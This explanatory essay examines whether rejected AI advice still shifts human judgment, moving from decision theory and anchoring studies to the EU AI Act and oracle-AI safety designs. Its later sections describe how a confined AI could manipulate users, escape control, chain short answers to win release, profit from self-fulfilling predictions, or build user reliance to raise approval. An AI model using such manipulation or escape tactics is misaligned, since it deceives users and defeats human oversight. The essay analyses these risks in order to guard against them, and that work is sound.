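Hiding an AI's estimate from a pathologist may be worthwhile even if she is free to ignore it. Decision theorists have proved a version of the argument that advice can't leave her worse off, because it adds to what she knows and takes away none of her options. But the proof relies on assumptions that people often fail to meet.

### Why free information should never hurt

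I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. In 1953, the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general theorem about when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. It implies that any source is at least as useful as none.

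Suppose a person must choose one of several acts, and u(a) measures how well act a turns out. Without advice, she chooses the act with the highest expected value, which we can call a₀. With advice, she sees a signal s and then chooses the act with the highest expected value given that signal. According to the theorem,

Σ P(s) × max E[u(a) | s] ≥ max E[u(a)]

where "max" means the highest value among the available acts. The left side is the average value of choosing after the signal, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. The proof takes two lines:

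max E[u(a) | s] ≥ E[u(a₀) | s] for every signal s

Σ P(s) × max E[u(a) | s] ≥ Σ P(s) × E[u(a₀) | s] = E[u(a₀)] = max E[u(a)]

The opening line holds because she can still choose a₀ whatever the signal is. Averaging it over all the signals gives the theorem.

For example, suppose 30 of a doctor's 100 patients have an infection. Treating an infected patient scores 10 points, and treating an uninfected one loses 5. Treating everyone would score 300 − 350 = −50, so without advice the doctor treats nobody and scores 0. If an AI flags 24 of the infected patients and 14 of the others, treating only the flagged patients scores 240 − 70 = 170. If the AI flagged half of each group at random, treating them would score 150 − 175 = −25, so a doctor who knew the flags were random would ignore them and still score 0.

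The theorem concerns averages, so advice can still do harm in particular cases. Even the good AI leads the doctor to treat 14 patients unnecessarily.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof requires that a₀ remain available after every signal. An ideal reasoner can simply choose to ignore a signal, but a person has to make that choice using judgment the signal may already have shifted.

Suppose the pathologist would have estimated 22% on her own, and she sees the AI's 60% and rejects it, but it still has a weight of 0.1 in her judgment. She then writes 22 + 0.1 × (60 − 22) = 25.8%. If the true share is 20%, her error grows from 2 points to 5.8, and the sample passes the 25% threshold for a test it is unfit for. Often the same influence doesn't change the decision. If her own estimate had been 15%, she would have written 19.5%, which is still below the threshold. With an AI estimate of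 60%, only unaided estimates between about 21% and 25% are moved across it.

Over many slides, the loss depends on how bad the rejected advice is. If her estimates are typically off by 5 points and the AI's by 40, in unrelated directions, then

average squared error without advice = 5² = 25

average squared error with a weight of 0.1 = (0.9 × 5)² + (0.1 × 40)² = 36.25

Her typical error rises from 5 points to about 6. But as with the forecasters, a small pull does harm only when the advice is much worse than the person's own judgment.

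The theorem also assumes that people weigh the signal correctly. If the doctor believes the random AI is as good as the accurate one, she treats the patients it flags and scores −25 instead of 0. She would have done better without seeing the flags, even though she was free to ignore them.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the person knows how the source produces its signals, which is harder to know when whoever controls the source chooses the signals for their own benefit. Suppose the AI's maker earns money from each treatment and secretly sets the AI to flag all 30 infected patients and 65 of the others. A doctor who trusts the AI scores 300 − 325 = −25, at least until she notices how many patients it flags. If the maker instead set it to flag only 59 of the others, following the flags would give 300 − 295 = 5. Even a doctor who knew the policy would then follow it, though she would gain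 almost nothing. The theorem allows this, since it guarantees only that she does no worse than without advice.

Seeing the signal must not change the stakes either. A radiologist whose hospital stores every AI finding may face greater legal risk once the AI has flagged something.

Some of these failures are human weaknesses, but the theorem also has limits for people who reason well. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories now available. Such a person might say only that the chance of infection is between 20% and 60%, and often the evidence supports nothing more precise.

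### Harm from true information

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogs ways knowledge can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which is dangerous because it is correct and someone could use it. He leaves out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious.

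Several of his types apply to advice. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type of hazard | How the harm arises | Example with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Someone draws attention to a potent idea, even one that people already know | An AI mentions a form of fraud that an employee had never seriously considered |
| Evocation | The way of presenting information triggers an unwanted mental state | A vivid account of a rare complication frightens a doctor more than a statistic would |
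| Role model | A bad example influences people, even if they know that it is bad | A writer picks up the style of suggestions she dislikes |
| Biasing | Information triggers or strengthens a bias | A dismissed number shifts an estimate |
| Information-burying | Irrelevant information makes relevant information harder to find | Ten needless warnings hide one that matters |

A rejected estimate can be a biasing hazard even when it is wrong, although Bostrom's definition covers only true information. "The AI's estimate is 60%" is true of the AI even when 60% is the wrong answer for the slide. Similarly, in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, one of Bostrom's examples of a biasing hazard, participants saw a true fact about where the wheel had stopped.

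Rejecting advice is a fairly good defense against a wrong number but no defense against dangerous knowledge. Someone who reads correct instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous and decides not to follow them can still follow them next year, and her beliefs contain no error to correct. Someone who rejects a wrong estimate has no further use for it, and the harm comes from an unintended shift in her judgment. If the estimate keeps a weight of 0.1, her rejection has already removed 90% of its possible effect, and better evidence may remove more.

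Bostrom does not recommend suppressing information in general. He thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because ignorance has dangers of its own. For some biasing hazards, the solution may be to choose the format and context of the information carefully, and researchers running drug trials already keep patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. He also writes that "the gullible often have reason to avoid the highly persuasive", though an ideal reasoner would never have such a reason.

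### The curse of knowledge

People also struggle to set aside facts they know to be true. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) asked 51 business students to predict eight companies' 1980 earnings from financial reports. Other students later saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in and tried to guess the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the actual earnings, because the first group had not known them.

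The researchers measured the bias with a formula that has the same form as the weight of advice:

bias = (guess − original prediction) / (actual earnings − original prediction)

If the original students predicted $3.00 a share, the company earned $4.00, and an informed student guessed that the prediction had been $3.40, the bias is 0.4. Students who did not know the actual earnings guessed without bias, but those who did know them guessed too close to the actual figures, even though they earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the original prediction. Telling them the original prediction after each company made no detectable difference.

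In another version, students traded assets that paid out the original group's average prediction. Their guesses showed about half as much bias. Camerer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the less biased traders, who tended to know they were less biased and traded slightly more often.

One of the reports shows how the bias might arise. According to the report, an acquisition had reduced a chemical company's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would probably matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. A student who knew about this rise could easily think the remark had predicted it, and assume the original students had noticed the remark too.

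A pathologist who asks herself what she would have written without the AI faces a similar task, because she has to reconstruct the judgment of someone who knew less. If she makes the same mistake as the students, she will think her own answer would have been closer to the AI's than it would have been, and will underestimate the AI's influence. The size of the bias may be different for rejected advice, because the students were guessing what other people had thought and the information they had was correct. But the result is another reason to record an estimate before seeing the advice.

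### Decisions, consequences and judgment

Undoing advice could mean changing a decision, repairing its consequences or restoring the judgment of the people who saw the advice. Suppose the pathologist writes 27%, the laboratory runs the test and the test misses a mutation. A week later, the hospital learns that the AI's estimate was wrong. It can change the decision by correcting the record. It can repair some of the consequences by testing a better sample, but the patient has already lost a week. To restore the pathologist's judgment, it would have to get her to read this slide and later ones as if she had never seen the 60%.

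AI research mostly defines reversibility for systems that act on the world, so its definitions fit decisions and consequences better than judgment. *POLAR* (2026) gives the definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. Later researchers have treated reversibility as a matter of degree.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an AI agent's own beliefs from the state of the outside world. In this scheme, actions that leave the world unchanged never need undoing, and others are irreversible if nothing can compensate for them within acceptable limits. The person who reads an agent's answer is part of the outside world, and the answer may change her, so displaying it may not be harmless even if it changes no files or databases.

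*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, similarly distinguishes between undoing a stored fact, a half-finished task and an outside effect such as a payment. It describes the ability to undo outside effects as especially rare. Erasing the 60% from the AI's memory would undo a stored fact, but the pathologist would still remember the number.

Even in software, undoing an action takes preparation. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies 536 tools that AI agents use into five levels of reversibility. In its experiments with files, databases and web browsers, recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. Recording the pathologist's first estimate saves her decision but not the state of her judgment, and she will have read other slides since.

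Any definition also needs a baseline state for comparison. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied how to discourage AI agents from causing needless disruption, and showed that the choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent has reason to stop a diner from eating sushi, because eating it is irreversible. Undoing advice by this baseline would mean erasing everything the pathologist had learned since she saw the advice, including from other sources.

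An alternative baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, which is also the baseline behind residual influence. But in one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent penalized for departing from this baseline earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. If developers penalized an AI adviser for every lasting difference it made, it would similarly have reason to cancel out any improvement in people's judgment.

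Researchers can also train an agent to return its surroundings to their original state. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes earlier work that also uses such a "reset policy" to detect irreversible actions. Nobody has a reset policy for human judgment, and the lasting effect of Yoon and Fong's random prices suggests that time alone may not restore it.

However, the hospital can ask a second pathologist who has never seen the AI's estimate. This gives it an uninfluenced judgment of the slide, although it does not restore the first pathologist's. An institution can therefore undo the effects of advice even when the person who received it cannot. To do so, it needs a supply of qualified people who have not seen the advice and whose judgment the same AI has not shaped in earlier cases.

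### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly protects people's ability to change a decision. Under the current text on the European Commission's website, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, stop the system, and decide not to use it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

None of these provisions mentions an influence that remains after an override. Awareness of automation bias may make overseers more willing to reject bad advice, but it may not change the effect of the advice they reject. The right not to use the system protects overseers more, but only if they exercise it before seeing the output.

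The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people are more likely than one to catch a mistake, but if both have seen the system's match, it may influence both in the same direction.

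*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn doctors about automation bias, but they may have no time to act on the warning if their hospital gives them 30 seconds per scan.

Article 14 does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, leaving its wording unchanged. It will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some uses in hiring and policing. For AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

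The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonized standards, on quality management. They could still use the others to ask developers to measure whether their system's advice influences people who reject it.

### The objection that all speech leaves traces

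Defenders of advice-only AI can reply that everything people hear or read changes them a little, whether it comes from a colleague, a newspaper or a textbook. The evidence supports them, since most judge-advisor experiments were designed around human advice, and Hütter and Fiedler found no difference between numbers attributed to a human and numbers attributed to a computer. If advice is reversible only when it leaves no trace, human advice isn't reversible either, and few people would want to give it up.

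This is a good objection to a standard that forbids every trace. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar flaw in measures that ask only whether an agent can return to the baseline. Such a measure gives the maximum penalty for breaking one vase, so breaking a hundred costs the agent nothing extra. They propose a graded measure:

penalty = average over all states of max(reachability under the baseline − reachability now, 0)

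Suppose that without advice, a doctor could seriously consider any of ten diagnoses, and that we treat each diagnosis as a state. If advice leaves her unable to consider one of them, the graded measure gives a penalty of 0.1. If she can no longer consider five, the penalty is 0.5. The all-or-nothing measure would give 1 in both cases, because she could not return to her unadvised state in either. The graded measure counts only losses, so it would not penalize advice for helping her consider an eleventh diagnosis.

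By a graded standard, AI advice can be worse than human advice even if each piece leaves an equally small trace, because, as with the forecasters, many people share one adviser. Suppose 10,000 doctors each reject an estimate that is off by 10 points but still give it a weight of 0.1. Their average answer would typically move by only 0.01 points if they had different advisers with unrelated errors, but by a full point if they all received the same estimate from the same AI. A textbook error could do the same, so the problem is the shared source rather than the use of AI.

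People also don't accept every lasting effect of human speech on their judgment. Courts keep some evidence from juries, and journals often hide authors' names from reviewers. Bostrom lists jury impartiality and the anonymity of reviewers among the accepted exceptions to a general preference for knowledge. These rules apply to particular decisions and leave people free to talk about almost anything elsewhere. A hospital could similarly hide an AI's estimate during a doctor's first reading of a slide and let doctors consult the AI freely at other times.

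In one respect, AI advice is easier to control than human advice. A developer can show the same recommendation to thousands of randomly chosen people, measure how far it shifts the judgment of those who reject it, and change the system if the shift is too large. Nobody can test a senior colleague's casual remarks this way. But the developer needs a comparison group that hasn't seen the advice, which becomes harder to find as more people use the same AI.

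## Safety proposals that confine an AI to answering questions

Whether people can undo the effects of advice matters more as the adviser becomes more capable. Some AI safety researchers have proposed making a very powerful AI safe by restricting it to answering questions. They call such an AI an oracle.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analyzed the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They worried that an AI much more intelligent than people would have great power over the future and might have flawed goals. Making such a system safe in general had proved very hard, but an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might be useful before anyone solved that problem because it could affect the world only through its users. Sarma and Hay suggested in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) that an oracle might even help researchers design safe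 autonomous systems.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next one, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range goals on their own. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's guide to the chapter, notes that a genie seems more dangerous than an oracle, but that ranking all three by safety is harder than it looks. For example, an oracle that works as intended can still serve a malicious user.

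Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not think confinement was enough. They warned that an oracle could persuade people to give it power by offering an end to war or disease, and that "genuine altruism is no defence against this". Sarma and Hay list several proposed controls, including physical containment, yes-or-no answers and resetting the AI after each question so that it cannot manipulate a user over a long series of answers. Resetting the AI erases its memory of earlier questions, but the user still remembers them.

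### The argument and its weak premise

The simplest safety argument for an oracle has three premises:

1. The AI can affect the world only through the answers people read.
2. People can reject any answer.
3. Rejecting an answer leaves people as they were before they read it.

If all three premises are true, the AI can change nothing unless someone accepts one of its answers. Advocates usually leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion depends on it, because a rejected answer could still change what people do.

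Residual influence threatens this third premise. Settlement demands influenced judges' awards even though the judges had to disregard them, and random prices still affected people's valuations weeks later. The second premise can remain true, since people can always say no, but they may use that power less well if earlier answers have shaped their judgment.

The third premise can fail with or without manipulation. An AI manipulates people when it chooses an answer for the effect it will have on them. For example, it might propose an outrageous plan that it expects people to reject, so that its next plan seems moderate. But an answer chosen for another reason, such as accuracy, can also shift people's judgment as a side effect. Most work on oracles concerns manipulation, while most of the experimental evidence on rejected advice concerns unintended influence.

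### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell proposed that developers build powerful AI as a "tool", like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He argued that such a system has no goal of its own and so no reason to trick anyone. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that "just make suggestions" doesn't specify a program, which still needs a criterion for choosing what to suggest. In his example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. If the AI selects answers by how accurate they prove and how cheaply the disease disappears, it might convince the patient that death is unavoidable and so drive them to suicide. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, added that companies and armies would replace tools with agents because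 agents are faster and more capable. He also pointed out that Google Maps already changes traffic through the drivers who follow its routes. Karnofsky's proposal removes one motive for manipulation, but it doesn't show that ignored suggestions have no effect on people.

### An AI that earns nothing when people read its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe two designs meant to prevent manipulation. They assume a worst case in which the AI is superintelligent, would earn the most reward by escaping human control, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it.

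Their first design is the counterfactual oracle. If the chance of hiding an answer is 1%, it works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The AI gives an answer, which nobody can see yet.
3. With a probability of 1%, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the true price, then scores the answer and rewards the AI.
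4. Otherwise, the AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

One version of the reward is

reward = I × −(F − o)²

where F is the true price, o is the AI's answer, and I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if people read it. The AI does best on average by giving the price it expects. If the price is equally likely to be 40 or 60, an answer of 50 always scores −100, while an answer of 60 scores 0 or −400, for an average of −200.

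The AI cannot raise this reward by manipulating people. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do next. The reward depends on the answer only when nobody has read it, so the answer cannot have affected the price.

The design works only for questions that someone can settle without reading the answer. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must test the treatment when the system hides the answer. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden. The first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, so its score would again depend on what an oracle had told people.

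Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, show why the design works by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. In their analysis, an AI can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the AI's reward. In an ordinary question-answering system, one chain runs

answer → state of the world → reward

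The first arrow lets the AI influence the world, and the second gives it an incentive to do so. The counterfactual oracle always lacks one of the two.

| System | Can the answer affect the world? | Does the state of the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question-answering system | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle when people read the answer | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle when the answer stays hidden | No | Yes |

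This result depends on the diagram being complete. The diagram covers a single question, but an AI that also valued rewards from later questions could use an answer people read today to make tomorrow's hidden question easier to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the AI's reward depend only on the current question, and they assume that the AI cannot tamper with the automatic scoring.

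### What the hidden answers leave unchanged

Even if the design works perfectly, people still read 99% of the answers, or about 9,900 out of 10,000. Suppose they reject a fifth of these, or 1,980, and the rejected answers differ from their own estimates by an average of 20 points. If each rejected answer has a weight of 0.1 in their final estimate, those 1,980 estimates move an average of two points toward the rejected answers.

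The counterfactual oracle does not prevent rejected answers from affecting people's judgment. It removes the AI's reason to choose an answer for its effect on people, but an estimate of 60% looks the same to a reader however it was produced. Hiding more of the answers would reduce people's exposure, but it would also leave them with fewer answers to use.

The hidden answers could still help researchers measure the influence. Because the system chooses at random which answers to hide, decisions people make without an answer could be compared with decisions they make with one. The comparison would have the same weakness as the bail trial in Dane County, since people who had read thousands of earlier answers might be influenced by them even when the current answer is hidden.

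### Limiting the AI to a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets the AI choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. A choice among n options carries at most log₂(n) bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 1,024 options carries at most ten. The AI may still have an incentive to manipulate people, but the list should contain nothing that would let it escape.

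People read every answer, so this design works badly when an answer can make itself true. Suppose the AI names the share it expects to rise most in the next week, and its reward is

reward = (n − rank) / (n − 1)

An AI asked which of five shares will perform best earns a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. If investors rush to buy whichever share the AI names, it can earn the full reward by naming one that they will push to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions for which announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

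Combining short answers can also defeat the limit. Suppose people consider any five-bit message safe but need a ten-bit answer, so they ask one AI for the first half and another for the second. Each half could be harmless alone, but the whole message could persuade people to release both AIs. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first half and rewarding the first AI before asking the second AI. But a reader who remembers earlier answers can still connect them, even if people checked each one separately. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text.

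The number of bits in an answer also doesn't limit how strongly it affects someone. The rigged wheel of fortune and the loaded dice each had only two possible results, or one bit of information, yet both clearly shifted people's judgments. Limiting bandwidth restricts how many different messages the AI can send, but a single message can still be a strong anchor.

The list excludes reasons and arguments, which probably reduces unintended influence. In the experiment with an assistant that argued for wrong answers, one-line hints persuaded far fewer students than conversations did. But a bare answer gives people less to examine when it is wrong.

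### Predictions that make themselves true

Some predictions change the events they describe. Everitt and colleagues mention a respected AI that predicts a company's bankruptcy and causes it by destroying investors' confidence. Similarly, suppose an oracle predicts how likely a bank is to fail. If it predicts a 5% chance, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it predicts a 98% chance, so many depositors withdraw their money that the chance becomes 98%.

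Both predictions are accurate once people have read them, but their expected scores differ. When a stated probability p is correct, the expected Brier score is p × (1 − p), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the first prediction and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the second. Lower scores are better, so an AI rewarded for accuracy would score better by predicting the failure and thereby causing it.

A depositor cannot protect herself by rejecting a prediction that her bank will fail, because other depositors may still panic. If she expects them to, she may withdraw her money even though she is sure the bank is sound. The prediction has then changed her decision but not her opinion of the bank's finances, much as an AI finding may lead a radiologist to order a scan for legal reasons alone.

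Researchers call such predictions performative. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, they occur whenever a model makes predictions about people. That claim is probably too broad, since a prediction that nobody reads or acts on changes nothing, but the problem is clearly common. It doesn't arise with the pathologist's slide, because an AI's estimate can change her reading but not the number of tumor cells.

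The counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to cause the bank's failure, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Its predictions can then be wrong when people do read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit followed the formula

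profit = 0.7 × profit if nobody had read the prediction + 0.6 × predicted profit

For a company that would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the prediction, the correct counterfactual prediction is 6, but reading it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle is not trained to give it. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for the ones people read.

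*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making predictors compete in a zero-sum game, in which one gains only what another loses. A predictor then gains no advantage by making the world easier to predict, because that helps its competitors too. The paper warns that AI systems might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions even if nobody trains them on the effects of their answers. For example, a model trained only on historical data might later operate where its predictions affect events, and select the predictions it expects to score best. This competition addresses the AI's incentives, but people would still react to its predictions.

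### An AI without goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" rather than confining an AI that may have dangerous goals. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. A Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals and few ways to act. They acknowledge that its answers would still affect the world through its users.

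*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the proposal, centered on a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Two features of its training should keep it from acquiring goals.

First, the training data separate facts from what people say. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company states that its product is safe, the data include the fact that the company said so but leave open whether the product is safe. The predictor should then learn to explain people's goals and persuasive language instead of imitating them.

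Second, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people read it. The predictor could forecast that a 98% estimate would cause a run on the bank, but nothing in its training would favor the estimate for causing one. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor "disinterested". A counterfactual oracle is also not rewarded for the effects of its answers. However, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle already has dangerous goals, while Bengio and colleagues try to prevent such goals from forming.

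Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The harms they consider would require coordinated errors across many answers. Few of the predictors that training could produce would make such errors, and training does not select for them. The proof covers hidden goals, but not human misuse or prediction errors caused by too little data or computing power. The design is also incomplete, because they specify what separating facts from statements must achieve but provide no finished algorithm for it.

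Their design also includes a partial defense against unintended influence. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if the system answers with the chance if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds is above a threshold, where

log-odds = ln[chance of harm / (1 − chance of harm)]

An answer that raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 3% increases the log-odds by about 1.12, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it. An answer that raises the chance of a poor decision from 10% to 10.5% increases the log-odds by only about 0.05, so the guardrail would allow it. A guardrail that checks each answer separately could therefore allow a long series of small shifts. It would also have to predict how answers affect people who reject them, with little evidence to learn from.

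If the predictor is accurate, its influence may do little harm, because a small pull toward a good estimate usually improves a person's own estimate. Self-fulfilling predictions are a harder problem, because a predictor could honestly give either answer about the bank. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that an oracle report a set of possible values instead of choosing one, to "remove the *choice* rather than the influence". For the bank, the set might run from 5% to 98%. The AI would no longer decide the bank's fate by picking a number, but depositors might find that range alarming too.

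### Why a small influence may be acceptable

Defenders of oracles can accept that rejected answers still influence people but argue that this is a minor problem compared with the dangers of a general AI. Armstrong (2013) warns that people may fall for an oracle's tricks or become dependent on it, but still considers oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". A general AI can say anything an oracle can, and it can also act without anyone's agreement.

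Suppose 300 of an AI's 10,000 decisions are harmful. If the AI acts on its own, all 300 take effect. If it only gives advice and people reject 200 of the harmful recommendations, 100 take effect. If the rejected advice still influences people to make a harmful decision of their own in 5% of those 200 cases, that adds ten, for a total of 110. The ability to reject advice has still prevented 190 harmful decisions.

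Unintended influence also tends to accumulate more slowly than manipulation, because shifts in unrelated directions mostly cancel out. Covert persuasion can be weak too, as in the eight-week chatbot experiment. But unintended influence can also be systematic. An image-recognition model that usually overestimates tumor cells would push every pathologist's estimates upward.

A manipulative AI could also focus on cases where a small shift would change the decision. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.1, a rejected estimate of 60% could push the pathologist over the 25% threshold only if her own estimate was at least about 21%. If the AI could choose a different number for each slide, it could say 100% and push her over the threshold from an estimate as low as about 17%. It still couldn't change her decision on most slides, which supports the defenders, though persuasive reasons might influence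 her more than a number alone.

This is a good reason to prefer an oracle to an agent with the same abilities and goals. But it replaces the third premise with a weaker one, that rejecting an answer leaves people nearly as they were, so the conclusion must be weaker too. Any one rejected answer can change little, but the AI's total effect depends on how many answers people read and whether those answers push people in the same direction.

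The comparison also depends on people continuing to reject bad advice. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that people will check answers less as they come to trust the AI. If they rejected only 30 of the 300 harmful recommendations, about 272 harmful decisions would take effect, nearly as many as if the AI had acted on its own.

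## A mathematical model of an adviser whose influence grows with use

How often people reject an AI's advice may depend on their earlier conversations with it. If so, a safety argument based on people rejecting bad advice could hold when they start using the AI but fail a year later. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this worry mathematically. In the model, the AI can only send messages, but those messages change how much of its advice a person follows.

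### How reliance grows and fades

In each round of the model, the AI sends a message and the person acts. The share of behavior that follows the advice is ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.2, the person does what the AI recommends in one round out of five on average, and does what she would have done anyway in the other four.

Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an AI for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but ε has risen.

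After each round, reliance changes according to the rule

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how much the message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how fast reliance fades. If ε is 0.2, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, ε rises to 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.208 in the next round. If reliance fades by 5% per round, ε falls to 0.19 + 0.008 = 0.198, so the person becomes slightly more independent. If every message builds reliance equally, ε eventually settles at η / (η + δ), which is about 17% with these numbers, or approaches 100% if reliance doesn't fade.

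Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, whether or not their advice is good. Oberman deliberately leaves the quality of the advice out of the model to find guarantees that hold however bad the advice is.

### When building reliance pays

The AI's reward is the user's approval. In the paper's example, the most helpful answer earns 1 point, and a message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it earns c = 0.1 points less. But a user who relies on the AI second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher:

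approval = points for the message + α × ε

With α = 1 and η = 0.01, one reliance-building message to a new user costs 0.1 points now and adds 0.01 points to every later round. Whether this pays depends on how much later rounds count. A discount factor, γ (gamma), measures this. A point in the next round is worth γ points now, a point in the round after that is worth γ², and so on. If reliance never fades, the message's later benefits are worth

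0.01 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.01 × γ / (1 − γ)

That gain is 0.09 points when γ is 0.9, which is less than the loss, and 0.19 points when γ is 0.95, which is more. The gain and the loss are equal when γ is about 0.909. Below this threshold, the best policy is always to give the most helpful answer.

Above the threshold, the best policy builds reliance early and then stops, because each message adds less as ε rises. According to the paper's formulas, when γ is 0.95, the policy builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows about 47% of the advice. This yields roughly 6% more total reward than giving only helpful answers.

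Short sessions can remove this incentive if ε returns to zero at the end of each one. In a 15-round session, a reliance-building message in the first round can bring benefits in only the 14 later rounds, and these are worth 0.097 points. In a 16-round session, they are worth 0.102 points. The best policy therefore builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

The switch has little effect in a 16-round session. Only the first message is worth using to build reliance, ε reaches just 1%, and the total reward rises by about 0.02%, an advantage so small that it might never be learned in training. The incentive matters much more in long relationships, where the gain is 6%.

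The AI's incentive to build reliance also depends on what its reward covers. A counterfactual oracle's reward must cover only the current question, which amounts to a γ of zero, so the oracle would have no such incentive in this model.

The example assumes that reliance never fades. In general, the threshold is

γ = c / (αη + c × (1 − δ))

If reliance faded by 5% per round, the threshold would rise from 0.909 to 0.952, and an AI with a γ of 0.95 would have no incentive to build reliance. If reliance faded by 10% or more, the threshold would be at least 1, and the AI would have no incentive to build it however heavily it weighted future rounds. The argument depends heavily on δ, which nobody seems to have measured.

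### What a check, a cap and a reset can limit

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee for herself whatever the AI says. In the example, she chooses in each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0. Without the AI, she always does the hard task. If the AI recommends the easy one, she can guarantee herself only 1 − ε per round on average.

The guarantee is the same if the AI always recommends the hard task. She does it every round and loses nothing, but she could not fully resist if the advice changed. By this measure, a patient who trusts a good doctor has also lost some power. The paper's overall index of loss accounts for this by including a credit for advice that helps, which here cancels the loss.

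The simplest safeguard is a check at launch, but Oberman proves that a low ε at launch sets no useful limit on the eventual loss unless developers also take into account how much the future counts. Developers might find that people follow almost none of the AI's advice, and that no single message can change behavior by more than the current ε. But this limit on single messages rises with ε, so it holds however large ε becomes.

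A cap keeps ε below a fixed level throughout. It limits how much of her guarantee the person can lose from then on:

loss ≤ cap / (1 − γ)²

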